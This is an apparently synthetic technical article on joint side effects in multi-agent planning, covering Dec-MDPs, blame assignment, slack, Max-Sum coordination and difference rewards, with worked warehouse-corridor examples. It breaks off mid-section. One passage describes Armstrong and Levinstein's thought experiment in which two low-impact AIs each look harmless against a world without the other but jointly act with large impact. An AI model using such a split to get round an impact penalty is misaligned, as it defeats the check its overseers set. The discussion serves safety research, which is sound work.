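# Joint negative side effects and blame assignment in multi-agent planning

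## What joint side effects are and how they are modelled

Multi-agent planning is the problem of choosing actions for several agents, such as robots or programs, that share an environment. The program that chooses the actions is called a planner. It uses a model, which is a simplified description of what each agent can do, what is likely to happen as a result, and how much the outcome is worth for the agent's task. Designers build these models around the task, so the models often omit harm that falls outside it.

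A joint side effect is an unintended harm, outside the agents' tasks, that arises from their combined behaviour and is absent or negligible when each agent acts alone. For example, two delivery robots may each pass through a corridor without trouble but block the people who work there when they pass through together. Researchers measure the harm done by the whole group as a joint penalty, then use a rule to divide it among the agents. An agent's share is called its blame, with no moral judgement implied. The agent can then add this share to its own planning model as a local penalty and plan again.

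### From one agent to several

The idea comes from work on single agents. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines a negative side effect as an undesired effect of an agent's actions that its model leaves out and that occurs in addition to the intended effects. Its example is a robot that pushes a box across a room as fast as it can. The robot's model includes everything that affects speed but nothing about the rug on the shortest route, so the robot drags the box over the rug and dirties it, which the model does not count as an error.

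Such harms differ in ways that affect the remedy. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, classify them by severity, reversibility and avoidability, among other properties. For example, a self-driving car cannot avoid splashing pedestrians if every road to its destination has puddles. Avoidability is harder to define with several agents, because a harm that no agent can prevent alone may be easy for two of them to prevent together.

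*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) extends the definition to groups. It studies robots that cause no harm or negligible harm when each follows its plan in isolation, but cause harm when all follow their plans at once. In its main example, several warehouse robots carry large shelves through the same narrow corridor and block it for human workers. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) describes four robots that push boxes, each in its own area. The robots never collide and don't need to coordinate to do their tasks, but some floors make a loud noise when neighbouring robots push at the same time.

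Both teams narrow the problem further. Choudhury and colleagues assume that each harm arises from interaction among only a small subset of the agents, that it is undesirable but not catastrophic, and that it results immediately from the agents' actions in a given state. This last assumption rules out damage that accumulates, such as the slow poisoning of a reef. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that the harm does not stop any agent from finishing its task and that the agents know nothing about it in advance except the penalty they receive. These restrictions are sizeable, but they suit problems such as a blocked corridor.

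### States, actions and policies

The usual model for one agent acting under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Its *states* describe the agent's possible situations. In the warehouse simulation of Rustagi and Saisubramanian, a robot's state records its position, the size of the shelf it carries (big, small or none), how far along the shelf is in processing, whether the robot is in a narrow corridor, and whether the task is finished. The *actions* are what the robot can do next, such as move one square or pick up a shelf. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state. In the box-pushing problem of Choudhury and colleagues, a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and slips clockwise with probability 0.1. A *reward function* scores each step, often with a small penalty for every unit of time.

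A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state: "in the loading bay with a large shelf, go north". The value of a policy π from a state s is the reward the agent can expect to collect from there on:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · V(s′)

R is the reward for the current step, T is the probability of landing in the next state s′, and the sum is over all possible next states. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest value, which standard methods do efficiently. An agent's naive policy is the one it gets by solving the MDP for its task alone, before it knows of any side effect.

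### Why independent tasks split apart, and what joins them again

The corresponding model for several agents is the decentralized Markov decision process, or Dec-MDP. In *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004) illustrate it with two Mars rovers that explore neighbouring areas and cannot communicate while they work. Each rover's local state consists of its location, the data it has collected and the time left in the day. The joint state combines both local states. Only the rovers' combined observations determine the joint state, but each rover has to choose its actions from its own partial view.

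The rover problem has a property that simplifies planning a great deal. Rover 1's driving changes Rover 1's location and nobody else's, so each rover's next local state depends only on its own state and action. This is transition independence, and for two agents it means that the joint probability is a product:

T(s₁′, s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) = T₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) · T₂(s₂′ | s₂, a₂)

Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, give a case where transition independence fails. Two rovers push a movable obstacle from opposite sides, so where each ends up depends on what the other does. The warehouse corridor example may not fully satisfy the assumption either, since two shelves wide enough to block a person might well slow each other down too. A planner that assumes transition independence treats the robots as able to pass each other and counts only the inconvenience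 to the workers.

Suppose also that each agent fully observes its own local state and nothing of the others', and that the group's reward is the sum of the agents' separate rewards (reward independence). The value of a joint policy is then a sum with one term per agent. Each term depends only on that agent's policy, so maximising each term separately maximises the total. In Becker and colleagues' formal terms, the Dec-MDP decomposes into n independent local MDPs. For four robots with 1,000 local states each, this gives four problems of 1,000 states instead of one joint problem with 1,000⁴, or a trillion, states.

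In a small example, robots A and B each have a large shelf to deliver. The corridor takes 10 minutes and a detour takes 13. If only time counts, each robot picks the corridor without needing to know what the other does. If there is also a harm of 12 whenever both are in the corridor together, each robot's best route depends on the other's, so they can no longer plan separately.

| | B takes the corridor | B takes the detour |
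|---|---|---|
| **A takes the corridor** | 20 minutes, harm 12 | 23 minutes, no harm |
| **A takes the detour** | 23 minutes, no harm | 26 minutes, no harm |

A's detour prevents the harm if B is going through the corridor, but wastes three minutes if B is taking the detour anyway. A can therefore no longer choose its route from its own map alone, although its task hasn't changed. The transitions are still independent and the task rewards still add up, but the joint penalty depends on both robots' states at once. Becker and colleagues point out that a problem no longer decomposes if even one of the independence conditions fails, as one does here.

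Planning is harder when the joint reward cannot be split into a separate reward for each agent, as Goldman and Zilberstein's complexity results show. Deciding whether some joint policy reaches a given value is NP-complete when transitions and observations are independent but the reward can be any joint function. No known method solves all such problems quickly. Without the independence assumptions, the problem is NEXP-complete and provably has no polynomial-time solution. The difference comes from what an agent has to remember. With independence, an agent needs only its current local state and the time, but in general it may need its whole sequence of observations. With two actions, ten possible local states or observations, and five time steps, Goldman and Zilberstein's counts give one agent 2⁵⁰ policies to consider in the independent case (about a million billion) and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ in the general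 one.

Splitting the joint penalty into local penalties is meant to let each agent plan alone again, which takes less computation. For example, A's own model can include a fixed penalty for being in the corridor with a large shelf. This penalty is only an approximation, because it applies even when B is absent and no harm occurs.

### Ranking the task above the side effect

The table above lists minutes and harm separately because time and the cost of cleaning a rug come in different units. Adding them into a single score would require someone to tune a conversion rate between them. Saisubramanian and colleagues avoid this with a lexicographic ordering, which ranks the task strictly above the side effect. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

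Applied strictly, such a ranking would not let a robot lose even one second to avoid dirtying a rug. The model therefore allows some slack, which is the loss on the task that an agent may accept to reduce side effects. The planner finds the actions that keep the loss within the slack and picks the least harmful of them. In the corridor example, robot A must take the corridor if the slack is two minutes but can take the detour if it is three. Slack also limits this loss, since an owner might prefer a dirty rug to a box-pushing robot that is ten times slower.

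Each agent in a group can have its own slack, which helps determine which agent changes its plan. If A may lose three minutes and B none, only A can take the detour. In their 2020 survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues call this task-first approach unsuitable for safety-critical harm, since it puts the task ahead of avoiding harm whenever the slack runs out.

### Four robots and a corridor

One example is enough to compare most of the rules for dividing blame. Four robots, A, B, C and D, each carry a large shelf through a warehouse with a narrow corridor. The joint penalty is 12 whenever two or more large shelves are in the corridor, and 0 otherwise.

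- **Case I:** A and B are in the corridor. C and D are outside.
- **Case II:** A, B and C are in the corridor. D is outside.

Measuring a robot's contribution requires a counterfactual, a comparison with what would have happened if something had been different. For every robot, the counterfactual is that it carries a small shelf instead of a large one, while everything else, including its position, stays the same. Small shelves do not count towards the penalty. This follows Rustagi and Saisubramanian, who compare a robot with itself carrying a box of another size. The swap is only used for measurement, because a robot ordered to deliver a large shelf cannot replace it with a small one. When the robot replans, it will more likely change its route or timing.

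In Case I, with A and B inside, giving A a small shelf leaves one large shelf in the corridor, and the penalty drops from 12 to 0. The same holds for B. Swapping C's or D's shelf doesn't change the penalty. So far, these results match what most people would say about who caused the blockage.

In Case II, A, B and C are all in the corridor with large shelves. If A had a small shelf instead, two large ones would remain and the penalty would still be 12. The same is true of B and C, so no single swap changes the penalty, even though the three robots are blocking the corridor together. Two swaps would bring it to 0. A harm is overdetermined when, as here, it would still have occurred whichever single agent had behaved differently.

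### Three shapes of penalty

How often overdetermination occurs depends on how the penalty grows with the number of agents involved. The running example has a *threshold*, with no penalty below two shelves and the full penalty of 12 for two or more. Choudhury and colleagues also use thresholds. In their second test problem, robots paint the walls of a building that people also use, and the penalty when more than one robot enters a corridor is 5, or 10 if a person is nearby.

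Harm can also rise faster than the number of agents. If every pair of large shelves creates a conflict and each conflict carries a penalty of 12, then the total penalty for N shelves is 6 · N · (N − 1). The penalty for two shelves is still 12, but for three it is 36, because they form three pairs.

Or the harm can *level off*. Rustagi and Saisubramanian chose this shape for their experiments, on the ground that it hardly matters whether ten or eleven robots are blocking a corridor. Their formula adds up terms for several features of the environment. For a single feature, such as large shelves in the corridor, it comes down to

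penalty = β · log(αN + 1)

where N is the number of robots with the feature, β sets the scale, and α, which must be positive, sets how sensitive the penalty is to additional robots. With α and β both equal to 1 and natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for one robot, 1.10 for two and 1.39 for three. The second robot adds 0.41 and the third 0.29. By the eleventh the addition is down to 0.09. The total never quite stops growing, but it slows to a crawl.

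For a fair comparison, the table below uses α = 1 and β ≈ 10.9 for the logarithmic penalty, so that two shelves incur a penalty of 12 under every shape.

| Large shelves in the corridor | Threshold | 12 per pair | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 12 | 36 | 15.1 |
| 4 | 12 | 72 | 17.6 |

In the row for three shelves (Case II), removing one shelf saves nothing under the threshold penalty, 24 under the pairwise penalty, and about 3 under the logarithmic one. So only the threshold produces the puzzle of Case II, where no robot makes a difference on its own. Under the other two, each robot's swap lowers the penalty, though only slightly in the logarithmic case.

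In the row for one shelf, the logarithmic formula gives a lone robot a penalty of 7.6, almost two-thirds of the penalty for a pair. This fits poorly with a definition on which the harm is absent or negligible when an agent acts alone. Choosing another α does not help. Since (1 + α)² is always greater than 1 + 2α, the penalty for one robot is always more than half the penalty for two, whereas for a harm that arises only jointly it should be less than half. The formula therefore describes a harm that each robot causes individually, with the harm per robot shrinking as more robots are added. Replacing N by N − 1 (for N of at least 1) would fix this, because one robot would then incur no penalty and the curve would still flatten.

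In experiments that use the formula, a method can therefore lower the logarithmic penalty without any coordination, just by keeping individual robots out of sensitive places, so one cannot tell from the score whether it has also learned to prevent the joint harm.

### Why checking one agent at a time misses the harm

The simplest safeguard is to test each agent by itself. In the running example, A, B, C and D each go through the empty corridor alone, and the penalty is 0 each time. These results are correct, but they give no information about what the four will do together, because a joint side effect by definition does not occur when an agent acts alone.

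The point has become practical as software agents multiply. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes multi-agent hazards that do not occur when agents operate individually and that single-agent safety evaluations cannot predict. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) formally defines an agent as safe in isolation when the system consisting of that agent alone is safe. It also observes that groups of agents often behave in ways that nobody could predict from one member. Beyond warehouses, *Worse Together* (2026) points to the computing clusters and merge queues (waiting lines for changes to shared code) that agents working for different people already share. It finds that giving each user a separate agent can itself create coordination problems that affect safety.

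A more ambitious safeguard is to make the agent's goal penalise its impact on the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose that an AI should maximise u − μR, where u measures success at its task, R measures how much the world differs from one where the AI was never switched on, and μ is the weight on R. If μ is large enough, the AI should do its task and change little else.

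Their thought experiment shows how two such systems can together have a large impact. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could deflect it if aimed correctly. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, since saving the planet is a very large impact. So the designers build two, Alice and Bob. Alice's task is to output the correct x-coordinate, and her goal gives weight only to worlds in which Bob is switched off. In those worlds the laser has no correct y-coordinate and misses, so her output has almost no effect and counts as low impact. Bob's task is to output the y-coordinate, with the roles reversed. Because both are in fact switched on, the laser gets both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

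Armstrong and Levinstein want this result as a way to get useful work out of systems whose goals would otherwise hold them back, and they note that it breaks down if the two can move around and notice each other. But the structure is the same as in the corridor: each contribution is harmless when measured against a world without the other, and only the combination has a large effect. They also warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large unwanted impact through their individual decisions, even if no specific one does. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, which they call a patch. It is hard to see it as more than that, because a similar indifference allows Alice's and Bob's outputs to combine.

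One could object that the baseline is at fault, and that an agent should judge its effects in a world that contains the others. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, take a step in this direction. Their agent learns by trial and error and earns, besides its own reward, a bonus that reflects how well others will fare afterwards. While the agent is still at work its reward is α₁ · r₁, its own reward r₁ times a weight. On reaching a final state s′ it receives

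α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

where F(s′) estimates what the others can expect to achieve from the state the agent leaves behind. F can be an average over possible futures or the worst of them, or it can count only losses relative to the starting state. The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". With α₂ = 0 the agent ignores everyone else. In one test an agent makes a salad in a shared kitchen. Without the bonus it leaves the fridge open and ruins the ingredients for whoever comes next, and with the bonus it closes the door.

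In that design the others act only after the agent has finished. The preprint by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), also titled *Be Considerate*, includes a version for agents that act at the same time, in which the learning agent receives a weighted share of the others' rewards at every step. In one example, two agents each need the only key to a workshop. When the learner ignores the other agent, it leaves with the key, scoring −24 while the other scores −123. A weight just above 1/90 on the other's reward is enough to make the learner return the key on its way out. This lowers its own score to −25 but raises the other's to −33, improving the combined score from −147 to −58. Above a weight of 1, the learner lets the other agent go first, scoring −33 while the other scores −25.

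In this experiment, however, only one agent learns, while the second follows a fixed script. The 2022 paper explains that this is deliberate, because the other agents may be humans, whom nobody can compel to cooperate, so they are "just part of the environment". This approach is sensible for one robot among people, but not for a team in which every member could change its plan.

Suppose every robot in the corridor example adopts a considerate reward, in which the harm to others is the workers' inconvenience of 12, and assumes that the other robots will keep to their naive policies. As before, the corridor takes 10 minutes and the detour 13. In Case I, A expects B to use the corridor, so taking the detour would add three minutes to A's trip and prevent the inconvenience of 12. With α₁ = 1, A takes the detour for any α₂ above one quarter. B reasons the same way about A, so both take the detour,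 although one detour would have been enough to spare the workers.

The outcome is worse in Case II. A expects B and C to be in the corridor, so two large shelves will be there whether A stays or leaves, and the side effect on the workers will be the full 12 either way. A detour would add three minutes to A's route without reducing the side effect. Raising α₂ doesn't change A's choice, because α₂ multiplies a difference of zero. The same calculation applies to B and C, so all three robots drive into the corridor and block it. If two of them had taken detours, adding six minutes in total, the corridor would have stayed open.

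## Learning the joint penalty and coordinating without blame

The robots in Case II could find the two detours that keep the corridor open if they compared combinations of routes instead of each choosing alone. Nobody would have to work out how much of the harm each robot caused.

Choudhury and colleagues build a method of this kind, called coordinated lexicographic Q-learning. People first judge joint actions, and a program generalises their judgements into a joint penalty. The agents that affect one another then learn in a simulator to pick joint actions with a low penalty, within the slack each has on its own task.

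### Asking people about joint actions

The agents need human feedback to learn about the side effect. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein had already used such feedback to learn a penalty for a single agent in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020). For a group of agents, the simulator shows a person a joint state and a joint action, such as two robots pushing boxes across neighbouring floors, and the person approves or rejects the action. Approved actions get a penalty of 0, and rejected ones get a positive, problem-specific penalty k.

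Nobody can judge every combination, so a random forest predicts the penalty for those that no one has judged. It combines the predictions of a set of decision trees, each trained on a random part of the answers.

The simulator can choose its questions in two ways. One is to draw joint states and actions at random from all the possible ones, without repeats, until the budget runs out. The sample is unbiased, but the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of robots. A box-pushing robot on a 5 × 5 grid, with or without a box, has 50 local states. If it has four moves, it has 200 combinations of state and action. Two such robots have 40,000 joint combinations, and five have 320 billion. In a longer workshop version of the paper, Choudhury and colleagues say it is often unrealistic to expect people to answer enough questions in large problems.

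With trajectory queries, the simulator shows the robots following their naive policies with an occasional random move, so every answer concerns a situation the robots actually reach. After they replan, however, their new routes take them into situations that no query covered.

Choudhury and colleagues tested both kinds of query with five robots. In box-pushing, random queries gave better results as their number grew, and came close to the results from a perfect model of the person's judgement. Results from trajectory queries rose and fell as more were asked, which Choudhury and colleagues attributed to poor generalisation to unseen joint actions. In the painting problem, random queries did better at first, but with more queries both kinds cut side effects by about 50%. Trajectory queries take less human effort but were less reliable in box-pushing, and people cannot keep up with random queries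 for a large team. Asking again along the robots' new routes after they replan might help, but the experiments did not include this.

### Splitting the penalty over small groups

The method takes as given an interaction graph, which records the groups of agents that can cause harm together. The joint penalty is the sum of the groups' penalties:

R(s, a) = Σ Rₗ(sₗ, aₗ)

Here l indexes the groups, and sₗ and aₗ are the states and actions of only the members of group l. With four box-pushing robots in a row, the groups are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. If all four push across noisy floors at once, each group incurs a penalty of 10 and the total is 30.

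A group can have more than two members, as it must in the corridor example. Penalties on pairs alone cannot reproduce the corridor's threshold, because they keep adding up as more large shelves enter. All the robots that might use the corridor therefore have to form one group, with a penalty of 12 whenever two or more large shelves are inside.

The method avoids blaming individual agents, but it still has to assign each harm to a group. When a person rejects a joint action of five robots, the designer can't tell from the rejection alone which neighbours made the noise. Choudhury and colleagues assume that the penalty divides among groups but give no procedure for dividing a single rejection among them. If the designer already knows that noise comes from pairs, asking about one pair at a time would solve this and reduce the 320 billion possible questions to 40,000 for each pair.

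### Choosing actions together

Each agent learns its own task by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. It keeps a table of Q-values, one for each state and action: the reward it can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. It then drops the actions that cost its task too much. Action a survives in state s only if

Q₁(s, a) ≥ max Q₁(s, a′) − η

where the maximum is over all the agent's actions and η is its slack for this step.

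This η is much smaller than the agent's total slack, δ. Choudhury and colleagues use a standard rule, which Rustagi and Saisubramanian write as η = (1 − γ) · δ. An agent that loses η at every step loses δ in total after discounting. The experiments use a discount factor γ of 0.95, which makes η a twentieth of δ. A robot would need 60 minutes of total slack to consider a single three-minute detour. In the earlier example, three minutes were enough because the route was the robot's only decision. The rule protects the task, but it is very cautious when a robot needs to deviate only once.

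The agents send their remaining actions to the other members of their groups and look for the joint action with the least harm:

a* = argmax Σ Qₗ(sₗ, aₗ)

Qₗ is group l's expected harm, counted as a negative number, so the highest sum means the least harm. Finding that sum is a distributed constraint optimization problem, in which each agent sets one variable and the total depends on functions that each involve only some of the variables.

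Choudhury and colleagues solve it with Max-Sum, an algorithm that passes messages between groups and their members. For every action aᵢ that agent i could take, group l sends it the best total within reach:

Mₗ→ᵢ(aᵢ) = max [ Qₗ(sₗ, aₗ) + Σ Mₖ→ₗ(aₖ) ]

The maximum is over the actions of the group's other members. The sum adds the messages that each of those members, k, has received from its other groups. After several rounds, every agent picks the action with the highest total over its incoming messages.

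Suppose robots 1, 2 and 3 stand in a row. Robots 1 and 3 have no acceptable alternative to pushing across their noisy floors, while robot 2 can push across or go round. Group {1, 2} sends robot 2 a value of −10 for pushing across and 0 for going round, and group {2, 3} sends the same. The totals are −20 and 0, so robot 2 goes round and both noises disappear. Robot 2 changes its route because it has an acceptable alternative, not because it caused more of the noise.

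The corridor is harder for Max-Sum. Suppose either route is acceptable for all three robots in Case II. A receives a message of 0 for the corridor, because B and C could both take the detour, and 0 for the detour, because B could go through the corridor alone. B and C receive the same messages, and if all three robots break the tie by choosing the corridor, they block it again. Learned values are rarely exactly equal, so such ties may be uncommon in practice, and adding small random numbers to the shared table would break them. The formula also ignores the robots' tasks at this point, so it doesn't favour two detours over three, since both bring the harm to zero.

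One member of each group, the delegate, stores the group's table and updates it after every step:

Qₗ(sₗ, aₗ) ← (1 − α) · Qₗ(sₗ, aₗ) + α · [rₗ + γ · Qₗ(sₗ′, aₗ*)]

Here rₗ is the penalty the group has just incurred, written as a negative number, sₗ′ is the group's next state, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1 and no later harm expected, repeated penalties of 10 move an entry from 0 to −1, then to −1.9, and so on towards −10. aₗ* is the group's part of the best joint action for the whole team. It can differ from the best action for the group alone, because a robot that belongs to two groups has to do the same thing in both.

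The method requires a good deal of communication. During learning, the robots exchange their remaining actions and the Max-Sum messages, and report their states and actions to the delegates. Afterwards, they still have to observe one another's states and pass messages at every step. They never share their task rewards or movement models, which Choudhury and colleagues consider a privacy benefit. The Mars rovers of Becker and colleagues could not use the method because they cannot communicate while they work.

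### Results with four to seven robots

In the box-pushing tests, each robot has its own 5 × 5 area, or 7 × 7 in the test with seven robots. The results are averages over five random layouts, each with five training processes of 2,000 episodes.

Two other methods serve as comparisons. In the first, each robot learns alone, without communicating, and the penalty is split equally among the members of a group, so each of two robots receives 5 for a noise penalty of 10. In the second, each robot also learns alone, but an oracle supplies its individual penalty. Choudhury and colleagues note that such an oracle is hard to obtain in practice because the harm comes from the robots' interaction.

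With six robots, coordination removed about 60% of the side effects, compared with about 50% for the equal split, and the coordinated robots gave up less of their slack. This is likely because two robots with equal penalties may both avoid the noisy floor when only one needs to.

In the painting test with five robots, coordination tended to beat the equal split once the allowed slack exceeded 40% of the task's value, though the robots used less than 5%. Such a gap would be expected under a rule that lets them use only a twentieth of their slack at any one step.

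The best result was a 90% reduction with seven robots, but achieving it used some of the robots' slack. The table gives the average percentage of slack used per robot in box-pushing.

| Robots | Area per robot | Coordinated | Equal split | Oracle penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 × 5 | 4.06 | 6.63 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 5 × 5 | 7.25 | 7.45 | 5.23 |
| 6 | 5 × 5 | 2.57 | 9.47 | 3.65 |
| 7 | 7 × 7 | 35.91 | 45.65 | 26.36 |

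Choudhury and colleagues do not define these percentages, which most likely measure the share of task value that a robot gives up. Elsewhere, the paper expresses slack as a percentage of the task objective. It also reports that six robots kept at least 90% of their original value, which fits the highest six-robot average of 9.47%. Each robot had 100% of its slack available in these tests. If that means the full value of its task, the share of slack used equals the share of value lost.

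On this reading, the seven robots gave up more than a third of their task value on average to remove 90% of the side effects, and one gave up 45%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the method works "without using much slack". That description fits the six-robot test, where the robots lost less than 3%.

The 90% also doesn't show that coordination gets better as teams grow. The areas became larger when the seventh robot was added, and slack use jumped under all three methods, so the larger grid may explain much of the change.

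Averages also don't show how unevenly losses can be distributed among robots. With four robots, the equal split left one robot with a loss of 21.64% and another with 0.54%. Coordination kept the largest loss in that test to 7.08%. The equal split evidently produces unequal losses because some robots can avoid the harm with little loss and others can't.

### How much the assumptions matter

Assuming a known graph is reasonable for box-pushing, where each robot stays in its own area and has fixed neighbours. In a warehouse, any two robots might meet in the corridor, and which robots interact keeps changing. A designer could put every possible group in the graph, but it would contain loops, and Max-Sum is guaranteed to find the best answer only on graphs without loops. The graphs in these experiments are all trees, which have no loops. Choudhury and colleagues name changing interactions as future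 work.

Noise-free feedback is a strong assumption because harmful joint actions can be rare. Suppose 2% of the joint actions in a random sample are harmful and a person answers wrongly 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the person correctly rejects 19 harmful actions and mistakenly rejects 49 harmless ones, so over 70% of the rejections are wrong. A random forest can smooth out some of these errors, but the robots would probably still use slack to avoid harmless actions.

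A yes-or-no answer also gives little information about severity. In the painting problem, the penalty for a blocked corridor doubles if a person is nearby, but a rejection looks the same in both cases. Harm that is not immediate is even harder to detect with this kind of feedback, because a person who judges one joint action at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

### How far the scaling objection holds

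Rustagi and Saisubramanian use blame to divide the penalty among the agents because they consider distributed constraint optimization "intractable for large problems", a claim for which they cite a survey. They test their method with up to 100 agents, whereas Choudhury and colleagues use at most seven. Rustagi and Saisubramanian do not compare the two methods directly, so their experiments don't show at what scale coordination fails.

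More recent work suggests that the size of the groups matters much more than the size of the team. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat every pair of agents as a group and coordinate them with Max-Sum. For each pair, a neural network estimates one Q-value for the task and another for the harm, here collisions. The agents then maximise the sum over pairs of

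Q(task) + λ · Q(harm)

where harm again counts as negative. The weight λ replaces the strict ranking of task over side effect. A designer can change it after training, and so try out different compromises without training again. All pairs share one network, so the number of models to train doesn't grow with the team.

Each agent has 25 actions, so each pair of agents has 625 combinations. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and Max-Sum runs for ten rounds, so choosing a joint action takes about 280,000 operations. Checking every joint action would take 95 trillion. With three agents, Max-Sum has no advantage, since it takes about 19,000 operations and checking every joint action takes about 16,000. With 100 agents, Max-Sum would need about 31 million operations, which is a lot for every step but not intractable.

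The objection is much stronger for larger groups. A group of three has 15,625 combinations of actions, and a group of ten has the full 95 trillion. But pairs are not always enough. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues give the example of a target whose state depends on simultaneous attacks by three agents, which no sum over pairs can represent. A sum over pairs can't represent the threshold penalty in the corridor either.

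The corridor is easier than the worst case because its penalty depends only on how many large shelves are inside. A planner could find the best choice with no robot in the corridor, then with one, then with two, without listing every combination, though neither method does this.

An answer that can be computed may still be a poor one. A graph of all pairs has loops once there are three agents, so Max-Sum may not converge. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues stabilise it by mixing 30% of each old message into the new one. They also prove a bound on the error in the learned Q-values for the version that uses tables instead of a neural network. The bound multiplies the errors from splitting the problem into pairs and from Max-Sum by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at their discount factor of 0.99.

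Their experiments use a single benchmark, in which agents must cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. They train each setting only twice, with different random seeds. With ten agents and λ = 1, the team covered 21.8% of the landmarks with 0.053 collisions per step. An earlier coordination-graph method that does not handle constraints covered 22.4% with 0.227 collisions per step, over four times as many. For the same λ, the collision rate per pair stayed between 0.0011 and 0.0019 from three agents to ten.

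Task performance suffered more, with the best coverage at any λ falling from 47.6% with three agents to 27.6% with ten. The paper also claims that its method beats every other method at all team sizes, but its results for ten agents do not quite support this. One competing method reached 17.4% coverage with 0.039 collisions, and a variant with a safety constraint reached 12.6% with 0.025. No setting of the coordination graph matched or beat either of these on both coverage and collisions. However, the competitors' results varied widely between the two training runs, so the comparison could easily change with more runs.

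Training also uses individual credit. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues reward a pair for covering landmarks by adding up its members' contributions, where each agent's contribution is the team's coverage score minus the score with that agent removed. This calculation needs the positions of all the agents, so training is centralised even though the agents later act on local information and messages. Collisions need no such calculation, because each one already belongs to a particular pair.

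## Charging each agent for the harm it adds

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues use subtraction to credit each agent for coverage, and the same method can divide blame for a harm. A program computes the joint penalty, recomputes it with one agent removed or replaced by a default, and charges that agent the difference.

The resulting signal is a difference reward:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

In this formula, z is what all the agents do and G is the group's result. For a side effect, G is the joint penalty written as a negative number. z₋ᵢ is what everyone except agent i does, and cᵢ is the default that takes agent i's place. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) uses this signal to train the routers of a data network. Wolpert and Tumer named it the "wonderful life utility" after the Frank Capra film, since it compares the world with one in which the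 agent never existed.

### Why an agent's own gain is the group's gain

Wolpert and Tumer wanted each agent's score to be *factored*. This means that when one agent changes its behaviour and the others keep theirs, its own score rises if and only if the group's result rises. The difference reward has this property because the subtracted term leaves out what agent i does. If agent i switches from action a to action b, that term stays the same and cancels:

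Dᵢ(b) − Dᵢ(a) = G(b) − G(a)

In Case I, where A and B block the corridor, A can switch to the detour. This raises both the group's result and A's difference reward from −12 to 0.

Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari point out in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* that the argument works for any subtracted term that doesn't depend on the agent's own move. It even works if the program subtracts nothing and gives every agent the full group result. But in a fleet of 100 robots, that result changes mostly because of the other 99, so a robot that learns by trial and error can hardly tell whether its last move helped. Subtracting the result the fleet would get without that robot removes much of this noise.

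Wolpert and colleagues compared difference rewards with a shared group reward on a packing problem, in which 20 agents each choose a bin for one item and the group tries to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with difference rewards used 3.3 bins on average, while agents with the group reward used 7.8.

The advantage also appears with modern learning methods. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, trained eight simulated firefighting crews and aircraft. After each step, the simulator replayed the fire with the same random events but without one agent's work, and credited that agent with the burning it had prevented. The average burn score, which measures how long the map's cells burned, was 20.9% with this difference reward and 26.6% with a shared reward. The score was lower with the difference reward in all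 eight pairs of training runs. The difference reward also outperformed a simpler individual reward that counted the cells each agent treated near the fire, so the gain did not come only from giving each agent its own reward. *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that drones learned faster from difference rewards than from the global reward, and the advantage was clearer with four drones than with two.

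### Ten robots and a bypass

Congestion is the standard example of a harm that agents impose on one another. In congestion games, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973, agents choose among shared resources, and the cost of each resource depends on how many agents use it. As *Game-Theoretic and Algorithmic Analyses of Multi-Agent Routing under Crossing Costs* (2026) recounts, Rosenthal proved that every such game has a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice.

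Suppose ten robots can each take a corridor or a bypass. The bypass always takes 1 minute. If n robots take the corridor, each needs n/10 minutes to get through.

| Robots in the corridor (n) | Minutes for each of them | Minutes the nth robot adds | Total for all ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 9.1 |
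| 10 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 10.0 |

A robot that considers only its own time has no reason to leave the corridor, because the corridor takes no longer than the bypass even with ten robots inside. All ten can therefore end up there, and their times then add up to 10 minutes. The total is lowest, at 7.5 minutes, when five robots take each route.

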